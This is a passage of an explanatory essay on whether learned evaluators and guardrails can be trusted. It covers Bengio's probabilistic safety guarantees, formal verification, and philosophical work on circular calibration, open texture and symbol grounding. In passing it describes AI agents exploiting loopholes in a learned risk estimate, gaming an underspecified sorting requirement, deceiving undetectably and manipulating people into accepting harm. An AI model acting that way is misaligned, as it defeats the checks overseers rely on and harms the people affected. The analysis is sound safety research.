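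An ambiguous rule can be handled in the same way. If it is unclear whether "advice about doses" includes reading out a packet, both interpretations can stay on the list, and a cautious guardrail will block the pharmacy chatbot from quoting the packet. This is safe under either interpretation, but it also blocks some harmless answers.

A practical guardrail would also have to calculate the posterior, which is intractable for theories about the real world. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate it, and they list the resulting errors as an open problem. They worry, among other things, that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The guardrail would then be a learned evaluator that the agent is optimising against, and the theorem about exact posteriors would not cover it.

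### Safety relative to what the data show

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes up the problem of the imperfect network. It describes a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The predictor's training data distinguish observed facts from claims, so a web page stating that a chemical is safe is recorded as "this author wrote that the chemical is safe". Whether the chemical is safe is a separate, unobserved variable, which the predictor must estimate because it helps explain what people write. This is meant to prevent the predictor from simply repeating what people would say.

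The predictor is "disinterested" because training rewards it only for matching the posterior given a fixed set of data, never for the consequences of its predictions. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the harm from a proposed action or answer, and withholds any that would raise the risk too much compared with giving no answer.

The danger that the paper addresses is a predictor that systematically underestimates harm, in a way that allows some harmful plan to succeed. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

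**P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R**

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small. The paper argues that R is tiny because a serious plan would need many coordinated underestimates, which random errors would hardly ever produce. It argues that C is modest because training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors and could favour them only by accident. Both arguments are plausible, but the system's design is still incomplete. For example, the paper states what the step that separates facts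 from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

The guarantee is relative to the posterior, the best estimate that the data and the prior support. The paper calls whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". Suppose two cleaning products react dangerously in a way that nobody has documented. The posterior might put the probability of harm at 0.1% when it is really 30%. A perfect predictor would report 0.1%, and the guardrail would let through advice to mix them. The theorem would still hold, because it also measures danger by the posterior. The paper also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and harm from people who misuse an accurate predictor.

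The 2024 and 2026 results therefore address different gaps. The earlier one bounds the true probability of harm, but it requires an exact posterior and a list of theories that includes the truth. The later one allows for an imperfect predictor, but it judges safety by the posterior itself. Combining them isn't straightforward. In the example with three theories, the posterior estimate is 1.3%, and a predictor that accurately reported this would allow the action even if theory C were true.

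### Critics of guaranteed safety

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs establish facts about symbols, which can only approximate the physical world. He thinks a strong guarantee against a serious threat would require a detailed model of things like the human body and accurate data about its current state, and that neither is likely to be available soon. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, has similarly objected that the difficulty lies mainly in the specification and the world model, so better tools for proving theorems leave most of the problem unsolved.

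Nora Ammann, one of the researchers behind the guaranteed safe AI proposal, accepts that nobody can model everything but denies that anyone needs to. In her replies, she offers three ways to manage without a full definition of harm.

**Conservative limits** keep a system well within the range known to be safe. An operator can keep a boiler below half its bursting pressure without knowing that pressure exactly. The model can be crude as long as its errors overstate the danger.

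**Recoverability** requires only that a simpler, trusted backup controller can always return the system to safety. Suppose the backup for the boiler needs up to a minute to cut the heat, and the pressure can rise by 0.8 bar in that time. The backup must then take over by 9.2 bar. Engineers have to verify the backup and the handover, and the AI system can take any action below that pressure.

An explicit specification lets people read, criticise and correct the standard a system has to meet. Even a flawed specification has this advantage over a standard that exists only in a network's weights.

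The first two replies are convincing for boilers, power grids and vehicles, where safe regions have measurable boundaries. They are much weaker for a chatbot, because no backup controller can make a user forget an answer and no known quantity measures how far a conversation is from causing harm. Conservative limits are possible, but in practice they mean refusing whole topics. The point about auditing applies more widely, since people can also read the categories behind a harm filter, although they can't read how the trained filter applies them.

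### Where the terms are already formal

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this architecture through its Safeguarded AI programme. In 2025 and 2026 it redirected the programme towards cybersecurity, where many requirements need no learned evaluator. For example, the requirement "This program never reads memory outside its assigned area" refers only to the program and the computer, so a verifier can interpret every term exactly.

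With such a requirement, the calculation no longer includes a learned evaluator's miss probability, and the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Optimisation pressure is also much less of a problem. An AI system can write both the program and the proof, because a small proof checker will reject any invalid step, however persuasive it looks. The developer doesn't have to trust the AI system or know how it works.

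A formal requirement can still be the wrong one. If a sorting program is only required to produce output that is in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. An AI system rewarded for meeting it might find that solution, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. People can discover such gaps by reading the specification, which is usually much shorter than the program. A proof that a program meets its specification also assumes that the hardware works as described. A proof that a hospital database releases records only to authorised accounts does not cover what a doctor does with a record after opening it.

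Formal terms can also make definitions of harm useful outside software. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to the drug aripiprazole, using a statistical model fitted to clinical trials. They expressed the dose in milligrams, defined utility as the reduction in a symptom score, and took a dose of zero as the default action. Maximising the average benefit gave a dose of 19.3 mg a day. A doctor who accepted a 2% smaller benefit could choose a lower dose that reduced the expected harm by 90%. The calculation depends on the statistical model and leaves out anything the symptom score doesn't measure, but a pharmacologist can inspect each of these choices and repeat the calculation with different ones.

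## Is the circularity vicious, and does human judgment escape it?

When a requirement contains a word such as "pedestrian", "harm" or "deception", people test an evaluator g by comparing its verdicts with labels, and the labels come from another act of judgment. Ancient Greek sceptics raised the general difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. This argument adapts the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* to g and its target concept C:

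1. People are entitled to trust g about C only if they have first compared its verdicts with cases where they know whether C applies.
2. They know whether C applies only through g or through another evaluator like it.
3. By premise 1, they must check that other evaluator before trusting it, which takes a further evaluator.
4. The supply of evaluators is finite, so the checks either stop at one that nobody has checked or return to one already in use.
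5. Neither ending entitles anyone to trust the evaluators in the chain.
6. Therefore nobody is ever entitled to trust g.

The argument also applies to thermometers and eyesight, so if it is sound, nobody knows even simple facts such as whether a kettle is hot. Most philosophers reject one of the premises, but they disagree about which. The choice matters in practice because a viciously circular check is worthless, but some circular checks still provide evidence about g.

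### Checking a source with its own output

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines this circle in ordinary perception. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the window, and a friend wants to check. The friend can look, study a photograph or read an instrument, but every check relies on someone's senses at some point. Even a long record of correct beliefs about birds can't independently show that the senses are reliable, because it takes the senses to establish that those beliefs were correct. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. Anyone who accepts the premises is already trusting the senses in practice, even though the conclusion isn't among the premises.

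Alston rejects premise 1, so he argues that such a record can still justify trusting the senses. On the view he favours, seeing a goldfinch justifies believing that one is there, unless there is a strong reason to doubt it. The observer doesn't first have to show that eyesight works. If they did, they would also have to justify their evidence that it works, then the evidence for that, and so on without end.

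This defence has limits. A circular argument from a track record can't persuade someone who doubts the senses, because that person won't accept its premises. It also fails to separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. The encyclopedia quotes a later book in which Alston concedes that people could defend crystal-ball gazing in the same way. It also describes an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which a driver called Roxanne reads "full" on her petrol gauge, concludes that the tank is full and counts this as a success for the gauge. After many such successes, she decides that the gauge is reliable without ever having checked the tank.

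A developer who tested a pedestrian detector on images that the same detector had labelled would be in Roxanne's position, and perfect agreement would be no evidence of accuracy.

Some self-checks provide evidence. The encyclopedia reports Alvin Goldman's point that if eyesight made random errors, it would produce masses of contradictory beliefs and people would notice. Systematic errors might produce no contradictions. Suppose a developer thinks a judge is probably reliable but may be erratic or consistently wrong. Testing whether it gives the same verdict when the wording of a case changes could reveal erratic errors but might miss consistent ones.

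| Possibility | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 50% | 90% | 68% |
| Erratic | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Consistently wrong | 20% | 90% | 27% |

Passing a consistency test almost rules out an erratic judge. But the odds that the judge is reliable rather than consistently wrong are still 5 to 2, and more consistency tests will not change them.

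Alston also shows that nobody can justify every source of belief at once. People can question any particular assumption, but only by relying on others. An engineer can check g against human labels, and the labels against a measurement, but each check relies on a judgment that itself needs support. This is true of all knowledge, so it is not a special objection to learned evaluators. Circularity is damaging only when, as in Roxanne's case, no step could reveal that the evaluator was wrong.

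### How Regnault chose between thermometers

Scientists once faced this problem with temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, compares thermometers filled with different liquids. All read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with even divisions in between. Yet when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Scientists couldn't find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

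In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, assuming the mixture's temperature would be halfway between the two, at 50°C. Mercury thermometers read about 48°C, alcohol 42°C and water 24°C, so he chose mercury. But his assumption holds only if water needs the same heat for each degree. John Dalton denied that it does, and testing this required a trustworthy thermometer.

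Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set a more modest test:

1. Build several thermometers of one type that differ in something that shouldn't matter, such as the kind of glass.
2. Make them agree at the freezing and boiling points of water.
3. Heat them together and compare the readings.
4. Reject the type if they disagree.

The test assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. Mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers, which measure the pressure of enclosed air, did much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and they stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C.

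Regnault needed no theory of heat for this, but he used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that errors in those readings hardly affected the result. An unreliable instrument can therefore help test a better one if its errors have little effect on the test.

Regnault hadn't proved that air thermometers were right. Two types of thermometer could each pass his test and still give different readings. One filled with a gaseous sulphur compound differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320°C. Granados Mateo (2026) writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that there was no final proof, and that scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough for further work.

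### Correcting a standard with its own readings

In 1854, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any substance. He set the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured how much the gases cooled, which showed how far each gas departed from an ideal one. They calculated that an air thermometer reads about 0.4 degrees too low at 300°C.

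NYU's notes describe how Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later made such corrections repeatedly. They wrote the departure from an ideal gas as:

**φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³**

Here p is the pressure, p₀ is standard pressure, T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice and T is the absolute temperature of the gas. But T is what the thermometer is supposed to measure, so the method is to insert the uncorrected reading for T, calculate φ, use it to correct the reading, and repeat.

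This works because φ is tiny. At 300°C and standard pressure it is about 0.00013, so an error of 0.4 degrees in T changes the correction by less than a thousandth of a degree. Each repetition makes the remaining error hundreds of times smaller.

A circular procedure of this kind can improve a standard if each round multiplies the error by a number well below 1. When developers train a new judge to copy an old one's labels, random mistakes may average out, but the new judge also learns the old one's consistent mistakes, so for those the number is close to 1. If the first judge always passes a certain kind of violation, a judge trained after ten rounds of copying may still pass it. The thermometers improved because Joule and Thomson's experiment supplied new information about gases, and a series of judges would also need new information about violations.

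Chang calls the process epistemic iteration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he and Bas van Fraassen think it escapes vicious circularity because scientists refine the concept and the instruments together. In their view, the circle looks vicious only to someone who demands a starting point free of assumptions. This amounts to rejecting premise 5.

Chang also denies that progress means getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a thermometer with temperature itself. Isaac (2019) replies in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that methods with different assumptions often produce the same number, and that this agreement is evidence of an objective fact. Granados Mateo gives the example of Claude Pouillet, who measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which works by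 electricity. The results converged at around −40°C.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods could share a bias. Isaac also limits his argument to measurements on a scale with defined distances, which excludes sorting things into categories. Two methods can easily agree on "yes" by luck, but hardly ever on a number to several figures. Luck can't plausibly explain agreement over thousands of images, but similar training data could, as the correlated errors of language models show. Thermometry is therefore a better precedent for measuring the distance to an obstacle than for deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

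### When nobody agrees which detector works

Regnault's colleagues at least agreed that there was a temperature to measure. Starting in 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other laboratories built detectors and found nothing, but it was unclear whether the waves were absent or the new detectors were poor.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied the dispute in the 1970s, called the problem the experimenters' regress. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but nobody knows the correct result until they have a good detector. Slides from the University of Pittsburgh list non-scientific reasons that physicists gave for their opinions of the experiments, such as faith in someone's honesty. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017),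 Collins concluded that calibration alone couldn't break the regress, and that an agreement from outside the experimental procedure did.

The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed with Collins, in work including *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999). He considers calibration a reasonable way to validate an instrument without assuming the disputed result. Weber's critics had fed pulses of known energy into their detectors, which registered them. But a laboratory pulse may not resemble a gravitational wave, and Collins thinks it takes judgment to decide whether one is a fair substitute for the other. On his Cardiff University page, Collins denies having argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. *The experimenters' regress* (2002) treats the disagreement as a repeat of the ancient debate about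 scepticism.

Later observations provided evidence that calibration alone could not. In 2015 the far more sensitive LIGO detectors recorded gravitational waves from two merging black holes. In 2017 LIGO and the European detector Virgo recorded two neutron stars merging, and a satellite detected gamma rays from the same direction less than two seconds later. Astronomers could therefore observe such an event without relying on a gravitational-wave detector.

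Deception detectors are closer to where gravitational-wave detectors were in the 1970s. Researchers calibrate them with lies that models are instructed to tell, much as physicists calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses, but these lies turned out to be poor substitutes for lies that models are trained to tell. Researchers have no established way to observe a model's deception by other means.

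### Cases that no definition foresaw

Regnault could assume that every object had a temperature, but there may be no settled answer to whether a word like "vehicle" or "harm" applies to a new case, however carefully anyone examines it.

Friedrich Waismann, in *Verifiability* (1945), called this open texture. He imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, and a metal that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Nobody has decided whether the first would still be a cat or the second would be gold. Open texture differs from vagueness because people can reduce vagueness by defining a term more precisely, but they can't write rules for possibilities they haven't imagined.

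A test set has the same limitation, because it contains only cases that somebody has met or thought of. Suppose a car approaches a person inside a three-metre-tall walking machine. A pedestrian detector will output "yes" or "no", but until someone decides whether this person is a pedestrian, the output is neither a miss nor a false alarm. More labels of ordinary people wouldn't settle the question, but a rule to keep a distance from every object would avoid it, because the rule doesn't use the word "pedestrian".

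The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that in such cases a judge must choose between competing aims, such as quiet for visitors and fun for children, because whoever made the rule never weighed them. Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that even clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. His example was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial.

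A classifier trained on labelled photographs of vehicles could recognise the truck perfectly without any information about why the park has the rule. An evaluator can do better if it has the rule's purpose as well as the labels and passes unfamiliar cases to someone with the authority to decide them. That person's decision then becomes part of the rule. If the evaluator decides those cases itself, it makes the rule without the authority to do so.

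Social scientists face a related problem with concepts such as poverty. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts are too varied to measure on one scale without losing part of their meaning. They recommend using several measures, chosen for the purpose at hand. "Harm" seems to be such a concept, so separate scores for injury, financial loss and distress may be more informative than one harm score.

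### What past examples leave open

Examples alone don't determine a rule, even for familiar words. Saul Kripke drew this argument from Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum they have done fits both rules, so those sums alone can't establish that 125 is the right answer.

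Labelled examples also fit more than one rule. The labels on a set of street photographs may fit both "pedestrian" and "upright figure with visible legs", which give different answers for someone in a wheelchair. The honest reporter and the human simulator in the guarded vault example also fit the same labels. In practice, a network's design and training make it more likely to learn some rules than others, and tests on new cases can expose a bad rule, but any finite set of tests still fits more than one.

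Looking inside the network doesn't remove the difficulty, because the weights determine what g will output for any image but not what it should output. Kripke makes the same point about calculating machines, where a breakdown counts as an error only because somebody intended the machine to do something else. He suggests that the standard comes from a community, which treats someone as meaning "plus" if their answers generally agree with everyone else's. For a classifier, the standard would then be how people use the word. Critics object that a whole community can be wrong, as when every annotator overlooks a figure in a dark photograph.

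Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that what a word refers to depends partly on the world and partly on other people. He imagined a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750 nobody on Earth could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam argued that people on Earth were still referring to H₂O when they said "water", because that was the liquid around them. He also observed that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet could talk about elms because experts can distinguish them.

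Suppose biopsies would find 50 cancers among 1,000 scans, and the radiologists who label the scans find 40 of them. A classifier that copies the radiologists exactly appears to make no mistakes when scored against their labels, but it misses 20% of the cancers. A better classifier that also finds 5 of the other 10 appears to raise 5 false alarms. Testers should therefore use the most direct evidence as their reference standard. For cancer this is a biopsy, and for pedestrians it is an inspection of the road. No laboratory test could be the standard for the whole of "harm", because harmful acts have no common composition that a scientist could discover.

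### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

Stevan Harnad described a further problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad proposed that a system should connect some basic symbols to the world by learning to sort what its senses detect. It could then define other symbols by combining the basic ones. For example, if it can recognise horses and stripes, it could learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

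On this account, a pedestrian detector that sorts camera images is grounded. It can still be unreliable, just as a network with a real connection to stop signs can miss faded ones.

LLM judges learned mainly from text, so their case is more disputed. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus listens in, learns the statistical patterns and begins to answer in place of one of them. When the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

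Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that language models' words may refer to things. They draw on Putnam and on Kripke, who pointed out that someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still refer to him, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to Feynman. Language models also get their words from people who used them to refer to things. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied in the same year that this argument works at best for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names. If they are right, the argument doesn't show that a judge's use of "harm" or "deception" refers to anything.

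The octopus comparison has also become less accurate, because many current models train on images as well as text, and some act through software and receive the results.

Settling the dispute wouldn't show how accurate a judge is. Roxanne's beliefs about petrol refer to petrol even if her gauge is broken, and a judge whose words referred to nothing could still match careful human labels on 99% of cases. The octopus example is a useful warning that learned patterns of words may stop matching the world in unfamiliar cases. Developers can test for that by giving the judge new cases whose answers people can establish without it.

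### People are learned classifiers too

The chain of checks usually ends with human labels, but people also learned what "pedestrian" and "harm" mean from examples. Nobody can find a rule for either word by inspecting a person's brain, and annotators often contradict themselves. If premise 2 counts people as evaluators "like" g, human labels don't remove the circularity.

One reply is that human verdicts partly determine what counts as harm. Whether a disclosure violates someone's privacy depends on what people are entitled to keep to themselves, and that depends on what they value and would agree to. If a model's verdicts on privacy permanently differed from everyone's, even after people had all the facts and time to reflect, it is hard to see what would make the model's verdicts correct.

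The reply covers only part of the concept of harm. For decades many people wrongly believed that smoking was harmless. People's values help determine that lung disease is bad, but not whether smoking causes it. In the causal definitions of harm, human judgment has this special authority over the default and the utilities, but not over the causal model. When an annotator labels medical advice "harmless", the label combines a value judgment with a causal one, and a clinical trial can show that the causal judgment is wrong.

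Not every human verdict has this authority. A contractor who spends thirty seconds on a transcript may not know what the people affected would object to. Optimisation pressure could also lead a system to persuade people to accept an injury, which might then seem harmless. The relevant verdicts must therefore be informed and free from manipulation by the system.

None of this applies to pedestrians, because a person is in the road whether or not anyone thinks so. People still have an advantage over a detector that has only an image, because they can walk over and look, and events can correct them. A driver who wrongly believes the road is clear may hit someone, even if every observer agreed with the driver, so premise 2 fails for pedestrians. Human perception is fallible too, but touch, measurement and collisions aren't subject to the same errors as a camera network.

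People can also contest each other's judgments. Someone harmed by advice that an annotator approved can complain, describe consequences that weren't in the transcript, or go to court. Language models can also give reasons and respond to objections, though their stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict, as is sometimes true of people. The advantage of human judgment comes more from letting the people affected object and requiring someone to answer than from anything special about human brains. A learned evaluator can be part of the same process if developers investigate complaints and correct the evaluator. Human annotators lose much of the advantage if nobody tells them how their decisions turned out.

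| Word | Do human verdicts help determine the right answer? | What can expose a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | No | Going to look, an instrument or a collision |
| Harm | For what counts as bad, but not for what causes it | Injuries, trials, complaints and argument |
| Deception by a model | Only for what the word covers | Sometimes the model's behaviour in other situations |

Neither reply helps much with deception. People can decide what "deception" means, but that doesn't settle what a model's goal was, and a successful deception may leave no sign that anyone could notice.
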